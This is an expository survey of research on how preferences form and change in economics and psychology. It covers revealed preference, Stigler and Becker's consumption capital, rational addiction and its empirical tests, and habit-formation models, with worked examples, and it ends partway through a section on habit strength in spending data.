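# Endogenous preference formation in economics and psychology

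## What it means for a preference to be fixed or endogenous

In economics and psychology, a preference is a ranking of options that, together with a person's beliefs and constraints, explains what the person chooses. Most economic models take preferences as given. The modeller specifies what people want, adds prices and incomes, and works out what they will buy or how much they will work. Economists call such preferences exogenous because they come from outside the model and nothing inside it changes them. A preference is endogenous when it depends on the choices, experiences or institutions under study, as when years of eating a food make a person want it more. Research on endogenous preferences draws on consumer economics, social psychology, the study of food and political economy.

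### The standard model of choice

The model begins with a set of options, such as the dishes on a menu, and a person who ranks them. Economists usually require the ranking to be complete, which means that for any two dishes the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They also require it to be transitive, which means that someone who prefers curry to noodles and noodles to soup must prefer curry to soup. Prices, income and availability then rule out some of the dishes, and the person chooses the highest-ranked one that remains.

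A utility function represents the ranking with numbers, giving higher numbers to preferred options. This is always possible for a finite menu with a complete and transitive ranking, because each dish can be scored by the number of dishes, counting itself, that rank no higher than it does. Curry gets 3, noodles 2 and soup 1. Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 300, 2 and 1 would represent the same ranking, and neither set means that curry gives some multiple of the pleasure of soup. "Maximising utility" here means only taking the best option available.

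If the curry sells out, the person orders noodles, but her ranking of the dishes has not changed. Much of the model's appeal comes from cases like this, where an observer can trace a change in behaviour to a constraint that anyone can check.

### Reading a ranking off choices

Preference rankings can't be observed directly, so in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring them from purchases, an approach now called revealed preference. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, give the rule in its modern form. If a shopper buys bundle *x* when bundle *y* would have cost no more, she reveals a preference for *x* over *y*. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that she never reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom, from 1950, also rules out longer cycles, such as revealing a preference for *x* over *y*, *y*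 over *z* and *z* over *x*. In 1967 Sydney Afriat made the idea usable with real data by proving that a finite list of prices and purchases fits some utility function if and only if it satisfies a slightly relaxed version of the strong axiom, provided that some small change in what the shopper consumes could always make her a little better off.

An invented example shows why the dates of purchases matter. In the first year every restaurant meal costs £5, and a woman buys eight mild meals and two hot ones for £50. She could have bought three mild and six hot for £45, so she has revealed a preference for the milder mix. In the second year mild meals cost £4 and hot ones £6. She now buys three mild and six hot for £48, although her old mix would have cost £44, so she has revealed the opposite preference. No single utility function of Afriat's kind fits both years, and an economist who insists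 on one ranking has to call her inconsistent. But her receipts would be the same if she had chosen sensibly each year and had come to like hot food in between.

Inference across dates therefore works only if the preference ranking stays the same, a condition that Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) state explicitly in *Prices versus preferences*. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, points out that a test of consistency has to assume stability, and vice versa. The evidence Jacobs surveys is mixed. Records of household spending over time rarely violate the axioms, but this is weak support because incomes mostly rose over the periods covered, which left few chances to observe a reversal. Laboratory experiments avoid that problem and have found substantial rates of violation. Tastes have little time to change during a laboratory session, so those violations look more like inconsistency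 than changing preferences.

### Three assumptions under one name

Economists who call preferences "fixed" may mean that they are consistent (complete and transitive at a given moment), stable (the same from one date to the next), or exogenous (unaffected by the economy or game in the model). Any of these can fail while the others hold. The woman in the example may have had a transitive ranking each year and a different one the next. Someone who always prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* has stable but inconsistent preferences. Tastes that change as people age are unstable, but they are exogenous to a model of the restaurant trade if nothing in the trade changes them.

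Preferences can also be both stable and endogenous, which is probably the most misleading combination. People's wants may hold steady for decades because the institutions that sustain them have held steady. A forecaster who treats those wants as given will do well until somebody reforms the institutions. In *Endogenous Preferences*, a survey of the field, the economist Samuel Bowles (1998) argues that if policies affect preferences, economists who ignore the effect can neither predict accurately what a new policy will do nor judge coherently whether it is a good one. He traces the assumption of exogeneity back to Thomas Hobbes, who asked his readers to imagine men springing from the earth full-grown, like mushrooms, with no prior dealings with one another.

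Economists had reasons for leaving the origin of wants to others. Milton Friedman, whom Jacobs quotes, described a division of labour in which psychologists study how wants form and economists trace the consequences of whatever wants people have. In 1973, Robert Michael and Gary Becker argued that no social science had a well-developed theory of how preferences form, so an economist who allowed tastes to change could "explain" any observation by saying that tastes had changed.

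That worry is serious, but it applies to both sides. Jacobs points out that no two choices are made in exactly the same circumstances, so a sufficiently elaborate fixed ranking can also fit any sequence of choices after the fact. Adams and colleagues proved a matching result for changing tastes. If the taste for just one good may drift, and the person buys a different quantity of it in every period, some pattern of drift will reconcile any finite record of prices and purchases with an otherwise fixed utility function. Purchases alone therefore cannot show whether a preference has changed. Other evidence is needed, and the kind depends on which rival explanation is being considered.

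### Four explanations of one changed habit

Suppose a person eats more chilli each year. The simplest explanation is that her constraints have changed. Chilli may have become cheaper relative to other food, her income may have risen, or a shop that sells chilli may have opened nearby. If so, her consumption should follow these changes, and she should go back to her old diet if they were reversed.

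She may instead have learned something. Chilli burns because capsaicin, its active compound, activates a receptor that normally responds to heat, and Scientific American's *On Capsaicin* explains that no tissue is damaged. A cautious eater who discovers this might start ordering hotter dishes while still wanting what she wanted before, a tasty meal that does her no harm. This explanation is more plausible if her orders changed after she learned the fact, and if the same fact changes what similar people order. Asking her may not help much because, as Jacobs notes, people absorb information from experience without noticing and may be unable to say whether they have learned a fact or acquired a taste.

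A third possibility is that her skill has changed, where skill includes what her body can do. She may have become a better cook, she may now be able to pick out flavours behind the burn, or her mouth may have grown less sensitive. The same spoonful then gives her a different experience, although her ranking of experiences has not changed. To check for cooking skill, one could serve her and a novice the same prepared dish. To check for sensitivity, one could adjust the doses until both rate the burn as equally strong, then ask each how pleasant it is.

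If she still likes the burn more than she used to, even with no change in prices, her knowledge or how strong the burn feels, her preference has changed. The preference is endogenous if the eating itself caused the change.

People who eat chilli tolerate its burn better than people who don't. Siebert, Lee and Prescott (2022), in *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake*, review a study of 32 Americans in which people who liked chilli gave the burn of capsaicin an average rating of 5.8, against 15.0 among people who did not eat it. That comparison cannot show whether the liking or the tolerance came first. In a study of 100 Americans in the same review, Paul Rozin and colleagues concluded that eating spicy food does reduce sensitivity, but that this is not the main reason people come to like it.

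A British experiment comes closer to isolating the cause, though it was very small. Twelve people ate a spiced meal once a week for five weeks, and their ratings of its pleasantness rose at both strengths served. Price can hardly explain the rise, since the researchers supplied the food. In a companion experiment, liking increased with the rated strength of the burn (a correlation of 0.41), the opposite of what we would expect if people enjoyed the dish because they felt the burn less. Nadia Byrnes and John Hayes, food researchers quoted in Popular Science's *Love Of Spicy Food Is Built Into Your Personality*, also read the wider literature as pointing to a shift in liking toward the burn itself, on top of any gain in tolerance.

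Often a researcher has only prices and purchases to go on, and then the explanations are much harder to pull apart. Adams and colleagues tried with British tobacco spending between 1980 and 2000, following people who were 25 to 35 at the start. They wrote a smoker's utility at date *t* as

*u* = *v*(*q*) + *α*ₜ*q*¹

where *q* is everything the person buys, *q*¹ is the quantity of tobacco, *v* stays the same throughout, and *α*ₜ raises or lowers the value of each extra unit of tobacco at that date. A fall in *α*ₜ works like a tax: the smoker behaves as if tobacco had become dearer. The team then computed the smallest changes in *α*ₜ that would make the purchases consistent.

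Tobacco's relative price rose a good deal over those years, but explaining the whole decline in smoking also required some change in taste in every group studied. Among light and moderate smokers, the taste for tobacco fell further in the more educated group, while among heavy smokers the difference by education was not statistically significant.

In this method, however, "taste" is whatever price and income leave unexplained. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of people in national surveys who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 25.8% to 80.6%. (The same paper's breakdown by education puts the 1984 figure at 40 to 45%, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but it was large either way.) If a smoker had always wanted to avoid heart disease and quit on learning of the link, these estimates would record a change in taste. Adams and colleagues suggest that information and the shift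 in taste are connected, but leave a formal test to later work.

### Bowles's test

Bowles, who approaches the problem through institutions, says that people's preferences have changed, and not just their behaviour, when the new preference explains what they do in situations distinct from the one that produced it. If an employer pays for cooperation and gets more of it, that shows only that people respond to pay. He calls the process of change internalisation: behaviour that began under particular circumstances becomes a general motive that operates without them. Suppose the chilli eater picked up the habit in a household where every dinner was hot, then moves to a town with bland food. If she goes out of her way to find chillies, she has internalised a preference for them, but if she eats the bland food contentedly, her old diet was an adjustment to what was on the table.

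As an illustration, Bowles cites an experiment that Paul Breer and Edwin Locke published in 1965. They had people work at different sets of tasks for less than four hours, without mentioning family, way of life or any other subject on which they measured attitudes. They reported changes in attitudes ranging from views on how best to organise a work group to abstract values about the individual and society. The experiment is striking evidence that the effects of a task can spread to distant subjects, but poor evidence that they last. Bowles also requires preferences to persist enough to explain behaviour over time.

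Bowles defines preferences broadly, as "reasons for behavior", rather than only as tastes for goods. They are the attributes of a person that, along with beliefs and capacities, account for what the person does. They include values, moral commitments, habits, addictions and the way a person construes a situation. The five ways in which he thinks economic institutions shape preferences depend on this broad definition. But counting the way a person construes a situation as a preference fits poorly with his own test, which requires an effect to be internalised. People may choose differently when the same options are offered as a market purchase and as a public service, but an effect that disappears with the setting has not been internalised. Bowles suggests that such choices might carry over into later ones, but says that he knows of no evidence that they do.

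The test is good at separating a changed preference from a response to prices, rules or rewards, because people leave those behind when they move. It is less good at ruling out knowledge and skill, which people take with them. The woman who moves to the bland town keeps what she has learned about chilli, her way of cooking it and any tolerance she has built up, and any of these could lead her to seek out peppers even if her underlying tastes had not changed. Skill is especially hard to rule out, and George Stigler and Becker based their 1977 defence of fixed tastes on accumulated skill of this kind.

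## The case for stable tastes: consumption capital and rational addiction

The maxim *de gustibus non est disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes") usually means that argument is pointless once a disagreement comes down to what people like. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed a different reading, that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", so people don't argue over them for the same reason they don't argue over the Rocky Mountains. This reading combines two independent claims, that tastes are stable over time and that they are similar across people.

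Stigler and Becker's case for stable tastes is mainly methodological. Under the division of labour that Friedman described, an economist who traces a change in behaviour to a change in taste has nothing more to explain, whereas one who assumes stable tastes has to keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes, including costs that nobody had thought of as prices. Stigler and Becker also shared the worry, raised in 1973, that changing tastes can explain anything, and wrote of the "endless degrees of freedom" such explanations have. An explanation based on prices can be tested because it predicts that people will buy less of something when its price rises. Stigler and Becker accepted that they could not prove their thesis directly and asked readers to judge it by its results, starting with addiction, custom, advertising and fashion, where tastes seem most obviously to change.

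### How music gets cheaper

Stigler and Becker assume that people want market goods only as inputs. Households combine these goods with time and skill to produce what they want, which the theory calls commodities. Households cannot buy commodities, but each commodity has a shadow price, which is the household's cost of producing one more unit.

The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker describe the same man with a utility function that never changes:

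*U* = *U*(*M*, *Z*)

*M* is the amount of music appreciation he enjoys and *Z* stands for all other commodities. He produces appreciation from listening time, *t*, and music capital, *S*, which is his accumulated ability to get something out of music:

*M* = *M*(*t*, *S*)

More of either input yields more appreciation, and capital also makes each hour of listening more productive. His capital at date *j* depends on his past appreciation and on his education, *E*:

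*S*ⱼ = *h*(*M*ⱼ₋₁, *M*ⱼ₋₂, …, *E*ⱼ)

Suppose an hour of his time is worth £20. As a novice, he gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening, so a unit costs him £20. After some years of concerts, he gets two units from an hour, so a unit costs him £10. He then consumes more appreciation relative to other things, as he would after any fall in price, but his ranking of *M* and *Z* has not changed.

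The full shadow price has a second part. Listening today also builds capital that will save time later, and Stigler and Becker subtract the value of that saving:

*π* = *w*/*MP* − *A*

*w* is the hourly wage, *MP* is the extra appreciation from one more hour, and *A* is the value of the future time saved. As he gains experience, *MP* rises, which lowers the price. But *A* shrinks as he ages, because he has fewer years left to use what he learns, and this raises the price. Stigler and Becker argue that the first effect should outweigh the second while he is young. Late in life the price may rise again, so they expect the attachment to music to grow more strongly in youth than in old age.

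Appreciation is hard to observe, though, and listening time does not necessarily rise with it. If the fall in price from £20 to £10 leads the man to increase his appreciation from one unit to three, his listening rises from one hour to an hour and a half. If he increases it to only one and a half units, his listening falls to 45 minutes. Time spent on music therefore grows with exposure only when demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that the quantity demanded changes proportionally more than the price.

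### Heroin, custom, advertising and fashion

Harmful addictions work the opposite way. In Stigler and Becker's example, a person uses heroin to produce "euphoria". Past euphoria reduces the consumption capital, so each further unit takes more heroin and the shadow price of euphoria rises. If that price doubles, a user who cuts back on euphoria by only a quarter will need one and a half times the old dose. Heroin use therefore rises even as euphoria falls, provided that demand for euphoria is inelastic. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, whereas most people would say that addiction causes the inelastic demand.

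Stigler and Becker treat custom as a way to save effort in making decisions. Gathering information takes effort, so a shopper may sensibly return to the same seller for a long time, especially when search costs are high relative to the item's price and prices elsewhere change slowly. They use the same reasoning to explain the common observation that the young abandon tradition faster than the old when a society changes permanently. Older people have more knowledge suited to the old conditions and fewer years to benefit from learning new ways, so they may adapt less even if their tastes are the same as those of the young.

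The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that advertising creates new wants. Stigler and Becker reply that it changes what people believe a product will do for them. If an advertisement persuades a buyer that a £100 necklace confers twice the prestige she had thought, the price of prestige to her has halved, and her demand for necklaces may rise while her desire for prestige stays the same. They allow that the belief may be false. In conventional theory, firms in perfectly competitive markets have no reason to advertise, but in Stigler and Becker's account, a jeweller competing with every other source of prestige may have more reason to advertise than a monopolist.

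Stigler and Becker explain fashion through social distinction, which each person gets partly from his own efforts and partly from how he compares with those around him. When others take up a new style, his standing falls, and he follows them to recover it. They infer that people in rich countries should pay more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even with identical tastes. They call these comments tentative and say little about why one novelty wins approval and another does not.

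### The rational addiction model

Becker went on to develop the treatment of addiction with Kevin Murphy. In Becker and Murphy (1988), *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, a person's utility at each moment depends on an addictive good *c*, other consumption *y*, and a stock *S* of past consumption of *c*:

*u*(*t*) = *u*[*y*(*t*), *c*(*t*), *S*(*t*)]

d*S*/d*t* = *c*(*t*) − *δS*(*t*)

In the second line, consumption adds to the stock while a fraction *δ* of the stock fades away. They still call *S* consumption capital, but the convention differs from the 1977 one in that smoking always adds to the stock, and the stock itself harms the smoker by lowering utility or earnings.

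The person is rational in the limited sense of following a consistent plan that takes the future into account. For a smoker, the full price of a cigarette is what the shop charges plus the money value of the harm it will do later. Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if consuming more now leads that person to consume more in future. A larger stock makes the next cigarette more desirable, but it also raises the full price. In the simplest version of the model the first effect wins when

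(*σ* + 2*δ*)*a* > *b*

where *σ* is the rate at which the person discounts the future, *a* is how much a larger stock raises the marginal utility of consuming, and *b* is how fast the marginal harm of the stock grows as the stock does. People who care little about the future are therefore more prone to harmful addictions.

When addiction is strong enough, the model has a tipping point. Below a certain stock, consumption falls to zero, and above it consumption keeps growing, at least for a time. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke just a little and why strong addictions end abruptly. A temporary shock can also have lasting effects. A soldier who takes drugs under the stress of war may pass the tipping point and stay addicted after the stress ends. Most American veterans who had been addicted in Vietnam gave up drugs after returning home, but many did not.

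The most useful prediction of rational addiction theory is that expected future prices affect consumption today. Smoking this year makes a person want to smoke more next year, so someone who expects cigarettes to be expensive next year has a reason to cut down now. In the older habit models, where tastes themselves change but consumers ignore this, only past and present prices matter.

### Cigarettes and milk

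Becker and Murphy's first evidence is that smokers respond to news about distant harms. They cite an estimate that by 1975, 11 years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, cigarette consumption per person was 34% lower as a result. This is good evidence against the view that most smokers ignore the future, but it doesn't show that they plan around a stock of past smoking, since people might simply have learned that cigarettes were dangerous.

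The formal tests look for foresight in records of prices and sales. In a simple version, where the effects of smoking last for one period, the model implies

*c*ₜ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*c*ₜ₋₁ + *β*₂*p*ₜ + *β*₃*c*ₜ₊₁

where *p* is the price. A positive *β*₁ means that past smoking raises present smoking, and researchers took a positive *β*₃, on next year's smoking, as the sign of foresight. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, found that lower past and future prices both tended to raise present consumption, and that the response to price was almost twice as large in the long run as in the short run. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, tested the model on separate groups of smokers and found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than others.

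Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied the standard method to Canadian data on milk, eggs and oranges. All three appeared to be rationally addictive, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes. Suppose milk sales drift slowly downward as families get smaller. Sales in any one year will resemble sales in the years before and after, so the estimates may suggest habit and foresight even if no one has planned anything. Auld and Grootendorst's simulations confirmed that false positives are likely when consumption is strongly correlated from year to year, or when demand drives even a small part of the variation in prices.

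Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, think the fault lies in the equation and that the theory can still be tested. They dropped next year's consumption and asked directly whether next year's price affects consumption now. In simulations, their version did not mistake mere persistence for foresight. They then applied it to the same Canadian data:

| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of next year's price (standard error) |
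|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 | 0.136 (0.120) |

All four goods show persistence, but only cigarettes show a statistically significant response to next year's price. Dragone and Raggi count a response in either direction as foresight, because people may stock up before a price rise. The estimate for milk narrowly missed significance, so milk might have passed this test again with slightly more precise data. Becker and Murphy make a stricter prediction, that an expected price rise should reduce current consumption of an addictive good. By that standard, the contrast between cigarettes and the other goods is fairly convincing, since the estimates for milk, eggs and oranges are all positive and their margins of error roughly exclude a negative effect as large as the one for cigarettes.

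There is some evidence that smokers look ahead, although this part of it rests on a few decades of annual national totals. They may not look ahead in the way the theory describes, however. Dragone and Raggi note that Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi built a version of the model in which smokers keep revising their plans in favour of the present. Smokers in this version also respond to announced tax rises, and no sharp test distinguishes them from the consistent planners in the original model.

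### Two descriptions of the same listener

Even a perfect test of foresight would not show whether tastes are stable. In a simple version of the music example, the music lover's appreciation *M* is his music capital *S* multiplied by his hours of listening *t*, and his fixed utility function is *U*(*St*, *Z*), where *Z* stands for other things. A second man has no music capital. He cares directly about hours of listening and other things, and experience changes how he ranks them. His utility *V*(*t*, *Z*) equals *U*(*St*, *Z*) at each date, but *S* now only measures how past listening has changed his tastes. If both men look ahead equally well, they will listen for the same number of hours at every date, whatever happens to prices and wages.

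Whether tastes are fixed therefore depends on what the tastes are for. The first man's ranking of appreciation and other commodities is constant, while his ranking of hours and other commodities changes just as the second man's does. Economists usually have data on hours and purchases, from which they cannot tell the two cases apart. Similarly, in Adams and colleagues' study of tobacco, a weaker taste for smoking has exactly the same effect in the equations as a tax. In *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (1985), the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg made a related point about Becker's theory as a whole, calling it a "rearrangement" of conventional consumer theory because the conventional theory can be derived from it.

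Jacobs's reply, that a fixed ranking can also be made to fit anything, applies here because nobody has measured consumption capital. If a man listens to more music each year, we can say his capital grew, and if he gives up music, we can say it decayed. Stigler and Becker say their explanations have to respect the law of demand, but the relevant price is a shadow price that depends on the unobserved capital. Advertising makes the problem worse, because the theory treats even a false belief about a necklace as a change in the price of prestige. It is hard to think of a change in taste that could not be redescribed this way. Stigler and Becker themselves said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

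The best reply from the Chicago side is that the theory makes predictions about prices and age that talk of changing tastes does not. That is a real advantage, but the reply is only partly right, because the predictions come mostly from added assumptions about how consumption capital builds up and how far ahead people look. Two papers that both keep tastes fixed lead to very different expectations about taxes. In 1977, Stigler and Becker expected a tax on a harmful addictive good to have relatively little effect on addicts' use. In 1988, Becker and Murphy expected a permanent price rise to have a larger long-run effect the more addictive the good, and they cited evidence that small rises in liquor taxes greatly reduce deaths from cirrhosis.

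The predictions about age are even less definite. Becker and Murphy reason that older people should be more likely to become addicted, other things being equal, because they have fewer years left to suffer the consequences. But they add that other things are not equal, because older people differ in health and circumstances, and heavy addicts are less likely to reach old age.

Becker and Murphy anticipated the objection that their theory differs only in language from one of changing preferences. They replied that rival accounts often describe two selves struggling for control, as when a smoker signs up for a course to restrain her later self, whereas their addict follows a single consistent plan. This distinguishes their theory from accounts of divided selves, but not from an account of one person who foresees that her tastes will change, since she would also cut down before an expected price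 rise. Dragone and Raggi similarly describe the model as one where people consider how their behaviour will affect their "future preferences".

The claim that people have similar tastes holds up less well, even within the Chicago work. Stigler and Becker wrote that assuming differences in tastes had never illuminated any significant behaviour, and that applying stable preferences consistently rules out discounting the future. But Becker and Murphy rely on differences in discounting to explain who becomes addicted. They suggest, for instance, that educated people smoke less partly because they are more patient. They also show that a short remaining life can mimic impatience, but this cannot explain why two people of the same age and life expectancy would differ.

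Measuring listeners' skill directly would help more than collecting further price data. A researcher could test what listeners can pick out in a piece of music, then see whether liking still grows with exposure among people of equal skill. If it does, music capital is not the whole explanation. Researchers could run a similar test on chilli eaters by matching the strength of the burn.

### Tailoring lessons in Delhi

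Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) tried to test the stability of tastes with an experiment, in another paper called *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They studied 121 women from poor districts of Delhi who had applied for a six-month course in stitching and tailoring. A public lottery gave places to 82 of them. All the women played the same two games before the lottery and again five months after the course ended. By then, the training had raised monthly income by 150% relative to the 39 women who missed out.

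In the first game, each woman received 50 rupees and could stake any part of it on a gamble with an even chance of quadrupling the stake or losing it. In the second, she filled small bags with beans for one minute. She could choose to earn 4 rupees a bag, or 16 rupees a bag if she filled at least as many as a randomly chosen opponent. The team also asked how many bags she expected to fill.

Average risk aversion and willingness to compete did not change significantly in either group. The women did become less overconfident, at first expecting to fill 2.86 times as many bags as they managed and a year later 2.15 times as many. Dasgupta and colleagues attribute this to experience with the task, and otherwise conclude that the women's preferences were stable after accounting for their changed opportunities. They reached essentially the same conclusion in the published version, *Searching for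 preference stability in a state dependent world* (2017).

The study's design is stronger than its test of Stigler and Becker's theory, because nothing the 82 trained women did could count against the theory as the team reads it. On that reading, a trained woman who behaves differently is responding to her new opportunities, and one who behaves the same has stable tastes. For example, the trained women's risk aversion varied more within individuals over the year than between individuals. The team would have counted this as evidence of instability in the untrained group, but attributed it to the trained women's new opportunities. Only the 39 untrained women could have contradicted the theory, and when their confidence changed, the team attributed the change to learning.

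Comparing the two groups is more informative. Training changed risk aversion by an estimated 0.05 (standard error 0.17), against a starting average of 0.76. A large rise in income therefore had no detectable effect, but the true effect could be as large as half the starting average.

The experiment gives no support to the idea that tastes are alike. The formal test of similarity was almost impossible to pass, since it required more than 90% of the women to fall within a tenth of a standard deviation of the average. But the women's raw choices clearly differed. In the first round, 38% chose to compete, and differences in all the measures remained after the team controlled for age, schooling, caste, marriage and household income. A defender of Stigler and Becker could still attribute these differences to unmeasured skills and experience.

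## Habit and path dependence in consumption

People who have consumed a lot of something often go on to consume more of it. Stigler and Becker explain this by consumption capital, whereas habit models explain it by a change in tastes. Economists developing these models in the 1960s and 1970s asked what a person with such habits would end up buying if prices and income stayed the same, and whether that depended on what she bought at the start.

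### The habit stock

A habit stock is a running total of past consumption in which older consumption counts for less. For a single good, the equation in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) reduces to the one Becker and Murphy used for addiction. If someone drinks two cups of coffee a day and a tenth of the stock fades each day, the stock settles at 20 cups, where the two cups added each day replace the two that fade.

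Pollak (1970), in *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions*, used a simpler model in which only consumption in the previous period affects current preferences. The consumer first buys a "necessary" quantity of each good, then divides her remaining income among the goods in fixed proportions. Part of the necessary quantity is physiological, and the rest is psychological and rises with how much of the good she bought in the previous period.

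Suppose she has an income of 100, two goods cost 1 each, and she needs 80% of whatever she bought of each good last period. Last period she spent 90 on good 1 and 10 on good 2, so she now needs 72 and 8. That leaves 20, which she splits equally, and her spending on good 1 comes to 82. In general, if she spent *x* on good 1 last period, she now spends

*x*′ = 0.8*x* + 10

Her spending then falls to 75.6 and keeps falling towards 50. If she had started at 10, it would have risen towards 50. Habit keeps four-fifths of the gap from one period to the next, so the gap halves in about three periods.

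### Persistence is not path dependence

This habit is persistent, because past spending affects present spending for a long time, but it is not path dependent. A process is path dependent when early events affect where it ends up, not only how fast it gets there.

For a path-dependent habit, suppose that the share of income the consumer wants to spend on good 1 depends on the share *s* she spent last period:

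*s*′ = *s*² / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²)

This rule squares the ratio between the two shares each period. If she spent 55 on good 1 and 45 on good 2, the ratio was 1.22, and it rises to 1.49, then 2.23, then 4.98. She comes to heavily favour whichever good she slightly favoured at first. The table follows both habits from two starting points, with income still at 100.

| Period | Fading habit, from 90 | Fading habit, from 10 | Reinforcing habit, from 55 | Reinforcing habit, from 45 |
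|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| 1 | 82 | 18 | 59.9 | 40.1 |
| 2 | 75.6 | 24.4 | 69.1 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 83.3 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 54.3 | 45.7 | 100 | 0 |

Two people with the fading habit whose consumption starts 80 apart end up consuming similar amounts, while two with the reinforcing habit who start only 10 apart end up consuming very different amounts. A one-off discount that moved someone from 45 to 55 would change her consumption permanently under the reinforcing habit but only temporarily under the fading one.

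Whether a habit creates path dependence depends on the shape of the feedback, so a strong habit alone is not enough. Each period, the fading habit shrinks any gap between two people by a fifth, while the reinforcing habit roughly doubles a small gap around the midpoint. Even if the consumer needed 99% of last period's purchases, she would still approach 50, though closing half the gap would take about 69 periods.

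Economists have used reinforcing habits to explain differences between groups. McCain (1978) modelled the cultivation of taste and found that it leads people to consume more of a good when their demand for what they perceive in it is elastic. The process can then have several equilibria, which McCain suggested might explain why populations divide into fans and non-fans, and why some countries drink coffee and others tea for no obvious reason.

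### Habits that people foresee

Pollak's consumer chooses what best suits her present tastes and ignores the effect on her later ones. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, call this myopic habit formation and contrast it with "purposeful preference molding", in which a person knows that today's choice will change what she wants tomorrow. In the fading-habit example, each extra unit of good 1 adds 0.8 of a unit to what she will need next period. A foresighted buyer weighs this added need against the benefit of buying more now, while a myopic buyer does not anticipate it.

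Hayashi (2025) lists rational addiction among the leading theories of habit formation in tastes, along with earlier work by Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal. In these models, the consumer can stick to her plan because she ranks whole lifetimes of consumption at once.

Foresight does not determine whether consumption is path dependent. The buyer with the fading habit is myopic and always ends up at 50, while Becker and Murphy's addict plans ahead and still has a tipping point. Foresight does affect whether people respond to expected prices, as smokers seem to.

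In *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, Day (1986) doubts that anyone could fully foresee these effects, since each choice changes the tastes by which the person will judge all later choices. Day expects people to plan ahead only where the consequences are dramatic and fairly easy to guess. This seems a sensible middle position, since someone may think hard before taking up smoking but not at all before switching coffee brands.

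### When one utility function can describe the long run

If habits eventually settle, an economist might hope to ignore them and write down a single utility function that predicts where the consumer ends up. This sometimes works. The buyer with the fading habit eventually spends half her income on each good, whatever the prices, and so would someone who had always had the fixed utility function

*U* = *x*₁*x*₂

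where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the quantities of the two goods. This long-run utility function gets the destination right but not the journey. If the price of good 1 halves once she has settled at 50 units of each, the function predicts that she will buy 100 units of it. In the first period she buys only 80, because she still needs 40 units of good 2.

No single utility function can account for the outcomes of the reinforcing habit. A person who starts at 55 ends up with 100 units of good 1, and a person who starts at 45 ends up with 100 units of good 2. If both maximise the same utility function on the same budget, these outcomes must be equally good. If the price of good 1 halves, the first person ends up with 200 units of it and the second still ends up with 100 units of good 2, so these outcomes must also be equally good. But then 200 units of good 1 would be no better than 100, which is absurd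 if the person likes good 1 at all.

A process can also fail to settle. Day gives an example in which heavy consumption of a good puts the person off it. If *z* is the share of income she spends on the good, it follows

*z*′ = *rz*(1 − *z*)

where *r* rises with income. When *r* is between 1 and 2, she settles into a habit. At 3.2 she ends up alternating between about 51% and 80%, and above roughly 3.57 her spending can become erratic and never repeat itself. Day suggests that a related model could explain drinking binges separated by long spells of near-sobriety. Léonard and Long (2014), in *Endogenous Changes in Tastes*, find something similar across generations: if inheritance strongly affects people's attitude to work, behaviour becomes completely unpredictable after a few generations.

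Peter Hammond's *Endogenous tastes and stable long-run choice* (1976) examines in very general terms whether a consumer's choices settle down over time. As Day summarises this line of work, stability is closely related to acyclic choice, which means that the consumer never goes back to something she has already rejected while prices and income stay fixed. Day thinks this is plainly false of people, because they like variety. His objection is fair for dinner on successive nights, but less so for a diet averaged over a year.

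Even habits that settle at the same place from every starting point may have no long-run utility function. Terence Gorman showed in 1967 that one exists only under stringent conditions. Von Weizsäcker (1971), in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes*, worked with two goods and tastes that depended only on the previous period's consumption, and conjectured that his results would extend to more goods. Pollak's *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* (1976) gave a counterexample. For the linear habits he studied, a long-run utility function exists only if short-run utility is additive, meaning a sum of separate terms, one for each good. The fading habit meets this condition, but utility from bread and butter probably doesn't, because how much someone wants more butter depends on how much bread she has.

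The two-good case is special because of a result in revealed preference theory. With only two goods, a consumer who never directly reverses a choice cannot make choices that form a longer cycle either. With three or more goods she can, and then no utility function fits her choices. This is why Houthakker needed a stronger axiom than Samuelson's, which rules out only direct reversals.

Von Weizsäcker later returned to the problem with any number of goods. He considered sequences of changes in which each step is an improvement by the person's tastes at the time. If no such sequence can lead back to where it began, then under some further conditions a "quasi-utility function" exists that also accounts for long-run demand. One of those conditions, stated in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker 2013), is that long-run demand must not depend on initial tastes. The theory therefore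 does not cover path dependence, where long-run demand does depend on them. In that case, the consumer may well get stuck with a basket that is better than anything close to it but not the best she could afford.

### How strong habits are in spending data

Most estimates of habit come from models of total consumption rather than of particular goods. In a common version, a person's satisfaction depends on

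*c*ₜ − *γc*ₜ₋₁

where *c* is consumption and *γ* measures the strength of the habit. If *γ* is 0.4, someone who consumed 100 last year and 100 this year is as satisfied as someone with no habit who consumes 60.

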